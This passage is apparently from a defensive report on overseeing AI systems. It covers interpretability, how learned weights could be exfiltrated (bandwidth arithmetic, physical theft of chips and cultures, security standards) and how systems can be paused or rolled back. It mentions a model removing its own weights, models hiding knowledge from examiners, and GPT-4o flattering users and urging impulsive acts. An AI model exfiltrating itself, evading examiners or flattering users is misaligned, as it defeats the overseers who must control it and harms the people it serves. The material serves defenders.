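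Imaging can show the activity of neurons that are too far from any electrode to be recorded. In calcium imaging, a laboratory adds a protein or dye that glows when a neuron fires and calcium enters the cell. A microscope can then film thousands of neurons at once and identify each by its position. But the glow fades slowly, so several quick spikes can blur into one. Voltage imaging is fast enough to show individual spikes, but it needs very fast cameras and bright light that can harm the cells. To measure the strength of a synapse, a technician can attach fine glass pipettes to two connected neurons, make one fire and measure the current in the other. This works for only a few pairs at a time, so it can't be used to measure all 800 million connections.

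Better instruments would probably help less with intervention. Laboratories can already silence neurons with drugs, or make chosen cells sensitive to light and use it to switch them on and off. But they can't return a culture to its state before the change and run it again, and the ability to do this made the test with Dallas and Sacramento so convincing. Zhou and colleagues dealt with the variability of tissue by running the same settings on several CL1s at once and combining the scores. This shows how a typical culture responds, but an investigator usually wants to know why one particular culture did something.

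Today's cultures are so simple that overseers may not need to understand much of what happens inside them. Zhou and colleagues' navigation task has three possible sensor readings and three possible moves, so nine percentages describe how often the culture makes each move after each reading. These percentages would change as the culture learned, and they would leave out any effect of earlier readings, but they would be enough to judge whether it was safe to let the culture steer on a simulated grid. A far more capable culture would face too many situations to list, so its overseers would need internal access, which tissue doesn't provide.

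### Does interpretability depend on a stable substrate?

Some AI safety researchers argue that interpretability is less secure than its results suggest because its methods assume a stable substrate, by which they mean a network's architecture and the software around it as well as the hardware. They say the field relies on two assumptions: that networks will keep a similar enough structure for today's tools to work, and that knowing this structure will let people predict what a system does. New hardware or a new architecture could stop these tools from working. A system might also acquire abilities from other programs, or change its own internals in ways that hide what it is doing.

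The evidence so far partly supports this. Moving a model from one digital computer to another barely affects an explanation of how it works, because the weights and calculations stay the same. The tools have also worked reasonably well on new models. Circuit tracing now works on models that process pictures, although experts still have to assemble the final diagram. Cammarata reports similar results for neurons in language models with 32 billion to trillions of weights. All of these models are transformers, though, so they are limited evidence of whether the tools would work on a different architecture.

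There has been one moderately demanding test, involving Mamba, a type of language model without ordinary attention layers. In 2024 Ameen Ali and colleagues showed that Mamba's calculations are mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of attention, but they had to modify existing tools to make use of this. The change of architecture created some extra work, but researchers could still apply some of what they already knew.

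A new architecture can even make a network easier to understand. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The designers of those improvements were only trying to help deep networks learn better, so the next popular change could just as easily make networks harder to understand.

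The argument applies better to changes in physical hardware. Yao and colleagues kept the same architecture and starting weights, and attention still shifted. Nobody can write down *J*, *d* or *e* for a living neural network, so its attribution graph can't be calculated.

Someone who knows a network's structure may also be unable to predict how the larger system will behave, as when an agent follows a rule in its notes. The owner can read the notes, but deliberate concealment would be a more serious problem. The unlearning results suggest that training can hide knowledge that the developer is trying to remove, even if the model does not intend to conceal it. Examining the neurons helped expose this, but a model that adapted to the examiners' methods might be harder to catch.

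An old explanation may still hold after the hardware or the model changes, and engineers can check by repeating the experiment that supported it. If a company moved a language model to an analog chip, for example, its engineers could suppress the features for Texas, switch on those for California and ask again for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If the model still answered "Austin", they would need to study it afresh on the new chip.

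## Work out how the learned state could leave its hardware

Exfiltration is the transfer of a system's learned state off its hardware without the owner's authorisation. The owner can estimate the risk in advance by considering how much a thief would have to move, which channels could carry it, and what the thief would need to make it work elsewhere.

### A terabyte through a narrow connection

A file of *S* bytes contains 8*S* bits, so a connection that carries *r* bits a second sends it in

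*t* = 8*S*/*r* seconds

A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte. Sending that file takes about 2.2 hours at a gigabit a second, or about 93 days at a megabit a second.

This is why a limit on outgoing traffic helps protect a large model, even if nobody recognises the theft at first. Suppose the owner takes a week to notice it and cut the connection. At a megabit a second, about 76 gigabytes would have left, less than 8% of the file, and a network missing the other 92% of its weights would not work. At a gigabit a second, a week is long enough to send the whole file 75 times.

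The owner should base the calculation on the smallest version worth stealing. Engineers often round weights to half a byte each with little loss of ability, which would cut the 93 days to 46. The limit also has to apply to all outgoing connections combined, since ten connections at a megabit each would carry the file ten times as fast as one.

Anthropic described its limits of this kind as preliminary when it introduced them in May 2025. It hopes to make them strict enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to finish the theft before being noticed. To set the limits, its staff had to find out what data was leaving its systems, which also made other intrusions easier to detect.

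Traffic limits do much less for a small learned state:

| Learned state | Size | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a trillion weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Language model with 7 billion weights | 7 gigabytes | 56 seconds | 16 hours |
| An agent's notes, a million tokens long | about 4 megabytes | 0.03 seconds | 32 seconds |
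| 300 prototypes learned on Loihi 2 | 384 kilobytes | 0.003 seconds | 3 seconds |

An agent's notes may contain customers' details or company secrets, and a limit that protects the weights for three months would protect the notes for only half a minute. The methods used to build a model are even harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, points out that a brief conversation can be enough to pass on some of them. It recommends splitting this knowledge up so that few people know all of it. Weights are easier to defend because they can stay in one guarded place and nobody can memorise them.

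### When the model has to answer the public

The limit on data leaving the building has to be high enough to let the model's answers through. One token of English is about four bytes. At the 62 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured for Claude Fable 5.1, one answer needs about 2 kilobits a second, so a one-megabit-per-second connection can carry about 500 answers at once, which might be enough for a research team.

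A company that writes a million answers at once needs 2 gigabits a second of outgoing capacity, and a thief who could use all of it could send a terabyte in 67 minutes. If the company divided the work among 100 data centres, each with its own copy of the weights, the limit at each would fall to 20 megabits a second, and a thief at a single site would need just under five days. Traffic limits therefore protect a model much better when only its developer's staff use it.

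Developers can also check that the outgoing text consists of the model's answers. A trusted computer reruns a sample of requests with the same weights and settings, and raises an alarm if the results differ by more than rounding would explain. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) sets the goal of making a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. By October 2026, Anthropic had built a prototype that checks whether the answers it sends to customers come from a particular set of weights. As part of the project, the company began attaching digital signatures to all its internal token traffic, and the signatures have exposed one rare but harmless fault.

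This check is possible because a digital model can repeat its work almost exactly. With an analog chip, the checker would have to accept larger differences because of noise, which would leave a thief more room to hide data. The check wouldn't work on a living culture, because it can't repeat an answer from the same starting state.

### Other ways out, and what a thief needs afterwards

Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive. According to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, developers have sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops, though they will probably confine them to data centres in future. Until they do, the inventory of possible exits has to include every laptop that holds a copy.

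Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and SecurityWeek warns that someone could steal and misuse weights without anyone noticing. To run the weights, the thief needs a computer with enough memory and software that arranges them into the right network. Companies rent out servers with eight high-end graphics processors, which have about 190 gigabytes of memory each, enough in total to hold a terabyte of weights. Many models have similar designs, so an owner shouldn't rely on keeping the design secret.

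An intruder can use a model without copying its weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key to several of its models, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report. They had access to one model, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the intrusion within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never had access to the weights. If they had copied the weights, they could have kept running the model after the key was shut off.

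### What the security standards ask for

RAND's main report on the subject, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), argues that an attacker with the weights would have almost unlimited ability to abuse the model. It identifies 38 distinct lines of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

RAND ranks defences by the attackers they could probably stop. Security level 1, or SL1, should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professionals looking for an easy target. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 is meant to stop most ordinary operations by the world's most capable cyber forces. An SL5 system could plausibly withstand even those forces' top-priority operations. Irregular notes that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 where it is available. This technology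 keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so someone who controls the rest of the computer still can't read the weights.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed draft requirements for the top level. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The weights are kept in "weight enclaves", groups of computers that run only approved software, inside a larger network with no outside connection. Each enclave occupies a single building, and hardware restricts how fast data can leave the enclave. Staff must carry any larger transfers on encrypted drives.

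The draft treats a model that tries to remove its own weights as a kind of insider. Most of the same defences would apply, because a hardware limit slows a transfer no matter who or what starts it. But this first version contains no measures specific to such a model.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the traffic limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that must leave the enclave. To reduce the output, they suggest removing the model's written reasoning before sending its answers out. Overseers often rely on that reasoning, so an owner who did this would have to put the people or programs that read it inside the enclave too. The limit may also make it impractical to train one model across several sites, which the draft lists as an open problem.

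RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes buildings designed only to run finished models. The design separates the parts of the system from one another and uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND says that proven technology is enough to build such a centre today, whereas Thiergart and colleagues' organisation is working towards SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The timelines differ partly because RAND's aim is more modest. Its centres would have fixed software and few connections, while a developer's researchers need to change things every day. RAND recommends its design for national security and emergency services, not for general use.

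Anthropic's current protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), are more modest. They include more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve any access to the weights. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections. It also recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 before models can stand in for the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, or automate the work of large research teams. But it says it can't commit to following that recommendation on its own.

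ASL-3, which is different from RAND's SL3, covers attacks by criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not by sophisticated insiders or by governments that use new methods. According to rud.is, Anthropic says no leading developer, itself included, could currently stop the attackers that ASL-3 excludes. The public version of the August report lists ten controls on access to the weights, but withholds caveats about six of them without identifying which six. An outside assessor therefore can't tell how well any one of the ten works.

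In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments, mainly to measure how much they slowed people down, and it now plans to run some models in isolation soon. It has also added goals for the physical security of its data centres. These plans are encouraging, but an assessor should give credit only for protections already in place.

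### Weights that anyone can download

None of these defences matter once a developer publishes the weights. In October 2026, the French company Mistral released the trillion weights of its Large 4 model, The Next Web reported. At one byte per weight, anyone with a gigabit connection could download them in the same 2.2 hours. Mistral can take the file off its website, change the licence for later versions or publish a corrected model, but it can't retrieve the copies people already have.

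A leak has the same effect. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating.

Publishing a model's weights has benefits, including for control. Cammarata, for example, could study the neurons of Qwen3-32B because its developer had released the weights. But a developer has little real say over who uses a model once the weights are public, so any testing for dangerous abilities has to happen before then. An owner who builds an agent on a published model can leave theft of those weights out of the assessment and concentrate on the agent's notes, passwords and any further training.

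### Chips that a thief could read or carry away

Most analog chips receive their weights from a file, and whoever trained the network usually still has it. That file needs the same protection as any other digital model, even if the weights are hard to read from the chip.

The chip itself is often readable too, because its makers need to read it. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues, 2025) describes an array of 256 cells that each store a weight as trapped electric charge. To write a weight, an engineer applies a voltage pulse, measures the result and adjusts it until it is close enough. A wrong measurement would lead to a wrong weight, so a maker who can program the chip accurately can also read it accurately, and so could a thief with the same access.

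Reading the weights accurately takes some knowledge of the chip. Input lines interfere with one another when several are active at once, so a cell's weight seems to depend on the activity of its neighbours. Filippeschi and colleagues compared four sets of test inputs and got the best results with small images like those the chip would normally process. With weights measured this way, their predictions of the chip's output were typically off by about 3%. Including the interference in their calculations reduced the error to about 1.5%. An owner should therefore protect the calibration data and the model of the chip's errors as carefully as the weights, because a thief who had them could roughly halve the error of a stolen reading.

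A maker could permanently disable the reading circuits after programming the chip. That would hinder a thief but also prevent the owner from recalibrating the chip or investigating a fault. Requiring a cryptographic key to use the circuits seems a better compromise, provided the key is not stored where a thief could find it. If the chip learned its weights on its own hardware, a thief would also find them less accurate on another chip.

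Someone who takes the whole chip avoids that problem, because its device mismatch comes with it. Filippeschi and colleagues intend their technology for edge devices, which process data where they collect it instead of sending it to a data centre. A camera on a lamp post or a sensor in a factory is much easier to carry off than a rack of servers. The chip's memory may also keep the weights for years after it is unplugged.

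For the processors in a weight enclave, Thiergart and colleagues require protection against physical tampering, which may include erasing sensitive data when the hardware detects an attack. A cheap sensor is unlikely to have such elaborate protection, and some designs couldn't erase their data and keep working. Raghav and colleagues' chip, for example, stores its network in fixed capacitors, so erasing the network would mean destroying the chip. A company that sold 100,000 of these chips would distribute 100,000 permanent copies of its network. The safest course is to put on such a device only what the owner could accept losing.

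A few experimental devices are so irregular that the only practical way to steal what they have learned may be to steal the device itself. *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware* (Rager and Webster, 2023) describes networks that form when a drop of liquid containing tiny wires is placed on an insulating surface. Every drop produces a different arrangement, so anyone could make another network cheaply, but it wouldn't have the same wiring or learned state. At present these networks have mainly short-term memory, so a stolen device might already have lost most of what it had learned.

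### Taking a living culture

To steal a trained culture in working order, a thief would have to take the cells and the electrode array together, because lifting the cells off would break their connections. The cells would also need life support during and after the move. The CL1 has life support built in, so its owner has to guard the whole machine. Locks, cameras and a record of who enters the room should protect against this theft better than any limit on network traffic.

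A thief who stole the culture would still need its encoder and decoder to tell what the neurons' activity meant.

An owner shouldn't rely too heavily on this. In Zhou and colleagues' navigation task, the three regions can be matched to the three moves in only six ways, so the missing decoder would be easy to work out. A more capable culture with thousands of inputs and outputs would be much harder to use without the right software. But that software is digital, and a thief who can enter the laboratory might be able to copy it as well.

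The short life of the learned state is a better protection. Suppliers already send living neurons by courier, so cells can survive a journey, but nobody seems to have tested whether a trained skill would. The pole-balancing organoids returned to their starting level after 45 minutes of rest, without being moved. Even a culture with a more durable memory would die within months, and a thief couldn't make a second one from it.

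The owner would also notice the theft of a culture because it would be gone, whereas a thief can copy a weight file and leave the original in place. This advantage comes from the tissue itself rather than from the low ability of today's cultures, so it should remain as they become more capable. The drawback is that the owner loses the system altogether.

### The computer around the cells

The digital equipment around a living system is the easiest part to reach. Tarre (2026) reports in *Cortical Labs CL1 commercial milestone after AUD $245k grant* that Cortical Labs now offers the public access to its cultures through a cloud service, with an interface that lets outside programmers write software for them. Such a service has accounts, passwords and stored data, and needs the same protection as any other cloud service.

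How much a digital break-in could expose depends on where the system stores what it has learned. The Braille system's classifier is small enough to email, but a thief would also need access to the three organoids it fits. Zhou and colleagues' list of stimulation settings would fit on a card, so no limit on network traffic could stop a thief from copying it. In that way, it is more like the know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss than like a trillion weights.

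Recordings can leave just as easily. If each of 59 electrodes picks up ten spikes a second, and each log entry takes eight bytes, a day's recording is about 400 megabytes. That would take 54 minutes to send at a megabit a second. The log might help someone train a digital imitation by distillation.

An intruder who controls the electrodes may also be able to damage the culture or change what it has learned, without removing anything. The service should limit the strength and duration of the pulses that any account can send, preferably in hardware that customers can't reprogram. It should also log every pulse somewhere an intruder can't alter, so that the owner can find out what the culture received.

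## Test whether it can be paused, saved and rolled back

An owner who finds that an intruder has altered a system, or that the system has learned something harmful by itself, will want to stop it and restore its earlier state. An off switch only stops it. Returning the system to a good state can take five separate operations, and a system may allow only some of them.

### Five operations

Pausing a system means stopping its actions and keeping its learned state intact, which stopping alone doesn't guarantee. Saving means making a record of that state that stays fixed as the system changes. Restoring means putting a saved state into working hardware and getting the old behaviour back. Rolling back means restoring a state from before a problem began, which loses everything the system has learned since.

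Loihi 2 is easy to stop but slightly harder to pause. It keeps its synapse tables in memory that needs power, so cutting the power erases whatever the chip has learned in use unless somebody has copied the tables first. A complete map of a living culture's synapses might preserve much of what the culture had learned, but nobody could restore a culture from the map.

A restore can also work perfectly but fail to remove a fault because the saved copy already contains it. Suppose a company saves an agent's notes every night and keeps the last seven copies. If someone planted a false instruction in the notes ten days ago, all seven copies contain it. Also keeping one older copy for each month would cost very little.

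Pausing, saving or rolling back a system doesn't undo what it has already done in the world. Sent emails stay sent, and a bank may not return a payment. A sudden stop can also cause damage. An agent moving customer records between two databases may have deleted a record from the old one but not yet written it to the new one, and a robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding. It is better to stop a system between tasks if there is time. Otherwise, someone has to find out what it left unfinished.

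### What a checkpoint contains

For a finished language model, the checkpoint is the weight file, together with small files that describe the network's structure and its list of tokens. Resuming training requires more data, because the most common training methods also keep two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients (the directions in which it should change) and one of their squares. If each weight and its two averages are stored at four bytes apiece, a checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up 12 terabytes, compared with one terabyte for the finished model's weights at one byte each. The checkpoint should also record how far training had got through the data and the state of the random-number generator. Without these, training can continue, but it won't follow the course it would have taken.

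The weight file doesn't include an agent's conversations and notes, the filters around the model, or the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation). An owner who wants to roll back an agent has to save all of these at the same time as the weights.

Even a complete rollback can leave an agent unaware of actions that still affect other people. Suppose an agent orders 500 chairs on Tuesday, and on Wednesday its owner restores its weights, context and notes to their state on Monday. The restored agent has no record of the order and may place it again. If the supplier asks about delivery, the agent may deny having ordered the chairs. The owner therefore needs to keep a log of the agent's actions where the rollback won't change it. Giving the agent the whole log is risky, though, because it may contain the message that made the rollback necessary, so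 a person should select what the agent needs to know.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a model with hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April it had released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made it flatter users much more. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly, and on 28 April it began returning users to an earlier version.

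Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 29 April that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would be finished for paying users later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The rollback therefore took about a day, after the faulty version had been in use for about three days.

OpenAI could remove the fault before understanding it. The company later said it had given too much weight in training to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings (The Decoder, 2025). The rollback gave its staff time to find the cause while people used a version whose behaviour was already familiar. However, a rollback removes the whole update, including any improvements.

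The rollback also couldn't undo the effects of what the model had already told people. For example, it couldn't restore the job of someone who had quit after an encouraging chat on 26 April. The flattery could also have continued in ChatGPT itself. If a user reopened an old conversation, the restored model would have the flattering replies in its context, and language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given.

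### Nineteen days offline

The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 was a pause rather than a rollback. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had the same underlying capabilities with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations (Fortune, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it, under export controls, to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Within hours, Claude's landing page showed one of them as unavailable (Miami Herald, *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*).

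Restarting took longer and happened in stages. On 26 June the government approved returning Mythos 5 to a limited group, which Fortune puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and DW reported that Fable 5 would be available globally the next day. Anthropic said access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services would follow as quickly as possible.

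Storing a weight file on a disk for nineteen days does not damage it, so the pause posed no technical problem. Customers lost access to the models, but this does not mean the models stopped running. The order concerned foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, and would not by itself have prevented American employees from running the models. An overseer who needs to be sure that a model is inactive has to check the computers rather than whether the website is available.

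Customers may not have got back the same system. Anthropic added new safeguards before Fable 5 returned, and within days some users complained that it had got worse. They could not tell from outside whether the weights had changed, the safeguards were interfering, or they were noticing faults they had missed before.

A developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the weights before and after a pause to show whether they had changed. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing a single weight would almost certainly produce a different one. The hash wouldn't cover the safeguards, so the developer should also run the same few thousand prompts through the whole system before and after the pause and compare the answers.

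Both companies could act quickly because they or their business partners controlled the computers the models ran on. A developer that had published the weights could not have done either.

### Chips that learn while they run

Engineers can restore a digital neuromorphic chip with fixed weights as easily as any other digital system, by reloading the original file. On-chip learning makes that file out of date and adds to what they must save. For Hajizada and colleagues' object-recognition system, this includes the prototypes on the chip, the host computer's table of categories and, in the full version of the learning rule, each neuron's learning rate.

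The saved copies have to come from the same moment. If an engineer saves the host's table at ten o'clock and the chip's memory at five past, any prototype the chip added in between will have no category in the saved table. The simplest solution is to suspend learning while saving everything. Storage is hardly a constraint, because saving the prototypes after each of the system's 1,000 training clips, at 384 kilobytes a time, would take up 384 megabytes.

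The version that runs on the physical chip allows a more precise correction than a rollback. It only adds prototypes, so an owner who learns that somebody mislabelled a mug as a laptop can delete the prototypes from that lesson and keep all the others. This nearly undoes the lesson, but some later prototypes may be missing, because the bad one could have matched frames that would otherwise have led the chip to store new ones. To get the state the chip would have reached without the mistake, the owner would have to restore the save made before it and repeat the later lessons.

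### Analog weights drift

On an analog chip, a weight can change after an engineer has written it, even if the chip learns nothing. The effect is well known in phase-change memory, which stores a weight in a tiny spot of material that is part crystal and part glass. The glassy part goes on settling after it forms, and the conductance falls roughly as

*G*(*t*) = *G*(*t*₀) × (*t*₀/*t*)^*ν*

Here *t*₀ is the time of the first reading after writing, *t* is the time since writing, and *ν* sets how fast the device drifts. *ν* is typically around 0.05. At that value, a conductance first read one minute after writing falls to about 70% of that reading a day later and 52% a year later, so most of the first year's loss happens on the first day.

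Multiplying all the chip's outputs by one number would cancel the drift only if every device had the same *ν*, and *ν* varies between devices. Two devices that start with equal conductances and have *ν* of 0.03 and 0.07 fall to 80% and 60% of their starting values after a day. A correction that suits the average device leaves the first about 16% too strong and the second about 14% too weak, which changes the balance between them and therefore the network's behaviour.

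An analog chip's weights keep drifting with the power off, though more slowly as time passes. A switched-off chip therefore computes nothing but isn't quite paused, in the strict sense of keeping the same learned state. In some other kinds of analog memory, trapped charge leaks out. The fixed capacitors on Raghav and colleagues' chip hardly change, but because they are fixed, nobody can update them.

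Writing the saved weights again does not restore them exactly, because writing is imprecise too. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula for this error that other researchers fitted to measurements from a 64-core phase-change chip. For a weight half the size of the largest in its column, the typical error is about 5% of the largest weight. Each write produces new errors, so loading the same file twice gives two different networks, and this weight will typically differ between them by about √2 × 5%, or 7%, of the largest weight.

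An owner should therefore save the data used for calibration as well as the weights. The converters that carry signals on and off the analog part have their own settings, which Chowdhury and colleagues choose by running a sample of data through the network. With that sample, an engineer can repeat the calibration after every restore. Saving only the old settings would be less useful, because they may no longer fit the chip.

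The same work suggests a way to make more of the system exactly restorable. Chowdhury and colleagues studied language models that use only a few of their many components, called experts, for each token. They propose running the experts most sensitive to noise on a digital processor, along with the parts that handle every token, such as the attention layers. Those shared parts hold only 5–6% of the weights. Their aim was to preserve accuracy without retraining, but digital components can also be restored exactly from a checkpoint.

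A chip that learned its weights on its own hardware is harder to save, because no original file of them exists. An engineer has to measure the conductances, which introduces errors, and writing the values back adds more. If the restored chip performs poorly, a little more training will often repair it, as it did for Jin and Chaffey's simulated circuits. That may be enough for a factory, but the extra training may remove the evidence an investigator needs to find out why the chip failed.

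### Living tissue doesn't stand still

A living system is easy to stop, because the attached computer can stop passing on the culture's moves within milliseconds. Pausing it is much harder, because the cells keep firing and still need life support. In most of Zhou and colleagues' experimental groups, staff changed the nutrient medium by hand every day, while one group relied on the CL1's built-in pump. Cutting off life support would stop the system permanently and destroy what it had learned.

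Zhou and colleagues' model assumes that neurons can change with no input at all, but it doesn't measure how fast an idle culture changes. The best measurement comes from Robbins and colleagues' pole-balancing organoids. After 45 minutes of rest, their performance was back at its starting level, which left them effectively untrained.

A shorter break may instead fail to clear out earlier experience. Zhou and colleagues rested their cultures for two minutes both between episodes, when they hoped learning would last, and between trials, when a clean start would have been better. They varied the order of the settings so that, for example, later trials didn't always use stronger pulses. This guards against systematic bias, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out carry-over from earlier stimulation. The deep Q-network in the same study doesn't have this problem, because a program can reset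 its weights to their starting values before every trial.

Drugs that silence neurons don't provide a true pause either, because the synapses that store what the network has learned can keep changing. In 1998 Gina Turrigiano and colleagues blocked the activity of cultured rat neurons for two days and found that the synapses between them grew stronger, apparently to compensate for the silence.

The digital parts of a living system can be rolled back like any other software, but the tissue may have changed since that software was saved. A decoder fitted to last month's tissue may read the culture's activity less well than the current decoder does, so an owner should test it on the culture before relying on it.

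### Freezing

If cells can't stay both alive and unchanged at body temperature, the natural next step is to try freezing them. Cold slows all chemical reactions, and extreme cold practically stops them. But ice crystals tear membranes and break the connections between neurons. To limit this damage, laboratories can soak the tissue in protective chemicals and cool it slowly, accepting some ice, or they can use stronger chemicals and cool it so fast that the water sets as a glass, with its molecules in no regular order. The second method is called vitrification.

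Xue and colleagues (2024) took the slower route in *Effective cryopreservation of human brain tissue and neural organoids*. They tested many protective chemicals on brain organoids and chose a mixture they named MEDY, which contains methylcellulose, ethylene glycol, DMSO (a common solvent) and a drug that helps cells survive. It worked on organoids resembling several brain regions and on brain tissue from a patient with epilepsy. Medical Xpress' *New technique to freeze brain tissue without harm* (2024) reports that the team followed the organoids for up to 150 days after thawing and found little difference from unfrozen ones, even after 18 months of storage. Refractor notes that only one batch was stored for that long.

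An organoid that survives thawing and fires normally may not have the same connections as before. Based on which genes were active, Xue and colleagues report that MEDY protects synaptic function. Other work has found that freezing that forms ice causes an obvious loss of synapses. A thawed organoid could presumably regrow some of them, and might then look healthy and fire normally without having kept anything it had learned.

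Stokes, Mojica-Perez and colleagues (2026) were dissatisfied with slow cooling, so in *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* they adapted vitrification, a method that fertility clinics use for eggs and embryos. They vitrified organoids about 0.4 millimetres across on the 20th day of growth, warmed them the next day, and compared them with never-frozen organoids from the same batches. At 30 and 90 days, the two groups matched in size, cell death and cell types. Between weeks 18 and 21, they also had similar firing rates and numbers of active electrodes when recorded on electrode arrays.

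A batch that spent more than a year in storage survived, but its organoids were smaller than the controls and contained more dying cells. This was a single batch, and it had been vitrified on day 35 instead of day 20, so the storage time may not be the cause.

The organoids were stored at 20 days old, when they had barely begun to form neurons, and nearly all the wiring that produced their later activity grew after they were warmed. The experiment is good evidence that a laboratory can store young organoids and grow them later. It couldn't show whether a mature network keeps its connections, which an owner would need to know before pausing a trained system.

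German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, tested mature tissue. At the university hospital in Erlangen, Germany, they cut slices 0.35 millimetres thick from the brains of adult mice. The slices contained the hippocampus, a region important for memory. After soaking them in increasingly strong protective solutions, the team cooled them to −196 °C at about 130 degrees a second, kept them at −150 °C for up to a week, and warmed them at about 80 degrees a second. (FAU's *Extremely deep-frozen region of brain can process electrical learning stimuli again*, the university's press release, gives −130 °C, which is roughly the temperature below which the tissue becomes glass.)

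The neurons became active again, and their small spontaneous synaptic signals were as frequent as in fresh slices. German and colleagues then tested long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of synapses after intense use that neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. They sent two one-second bursts of 100 pulses along a bundle of nerve fibres. About an hour later, the response had risen to 138% of its earlier level in the thawed slices and 158% in fresh ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only seven slices in one group and eight in the other, the test could easily have missed a real difference. At another set of synapses, the increase was larger in the thawed tissue.

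In thawed slices, one common type of neuron needed more current to fire than in fresh ones. How readily a neuron fires is part of a culture's learned state, so a network of these cells might respond differently after thawing even if every synapse survived.

German and colleagues also vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull, but only one attempt in three with the final method gave usable tissue. Slices of this kind deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours even without vitrification, so nobody knows how the thawed tissue would have fared over weeks.

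### Would a trained skill survive?

Nobody seems to have trained a neuron culture or an organoid on a task, frozen and thawed it, and found that it could still do the task. German and colleagues strengthened synapses after thawing, which shows that the tissue could still change in the way learning requires, but not that it had kept anything from before it was frozen.

The closest evidence comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm one millimetre long. *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans* (2015) reports that young worms taught to respond to a smell still did so as adults, after being vitrified and revived. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, a 2026 paper that shares an author with the worm study, notes that no independent group has repeated the experiment. The worm has about 300 neurons, and their wiring is nearly the same in every individual,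 unlike the wiring of a neuron culture.

There is reason to expect a well-established memory to survive. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the 2024 review *Structural brain preservation* notes that long-term memory comes through largely unharmed. According to the review, this is because the brain stores long-term memories in its structure and doesn't need continuous activity to maintain them. Short-term recall probably depends on more fragile cell states, which current methods are less likely to preserve.

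That distinction is a problem for today's trained tissue, whose skills are minutes or hours old. Stokes and colleagues' organoids spent 17 minutes in protective solutions before freezing and 14 minutes in other solutions afterwards. A trained organoid that forgot as quickly as Robbins and colleagues' did might lose much of its skill in those 31 minutes, even if the cold itself did no harm.

A fair experiment would therefore need trained organoids that went through all the solutions but were never frozen, and untrained organoids that were frozen. If the trained, frozen organoids did as well as the trained ones that weren't frozen, and better than the untrained ones, the skill must have survived freezing. Flat cultures pose a further problem because the electrode array would have to be frozen with the cells attached, and German and colleagues found that uneven cooling can crack even a bare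 slice of tissue.

### Why freezing gives a pause and not a rollback

If all of this worked, an owner could freeze a trained culture and thaw it a year later with its skill intact. That would be a true pause, and a valuable one, since cultures normally die within months. But the owner would be freezing the culture itself, not a copy, so they could not keep a backup while using it. If the culture learned something harmful after being thawed, they could not return to the earlier version. A digital checkpoint is still there after somebody restores it, so an owner can use it again after every failed repair.

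The nearest substitute would be to train several cultures on the same task and freeze all but one as spares. Each spare would have learned the task in its own way, so switching to one would mean using a different system, not returning to an earlier version, and the spare would need testing before use. Some spares would probably not survive. If one in three thawed successfully, as with the whole brains in German and colleagues' study, the owner would need eight spares for a 95% chance that at least one worked.

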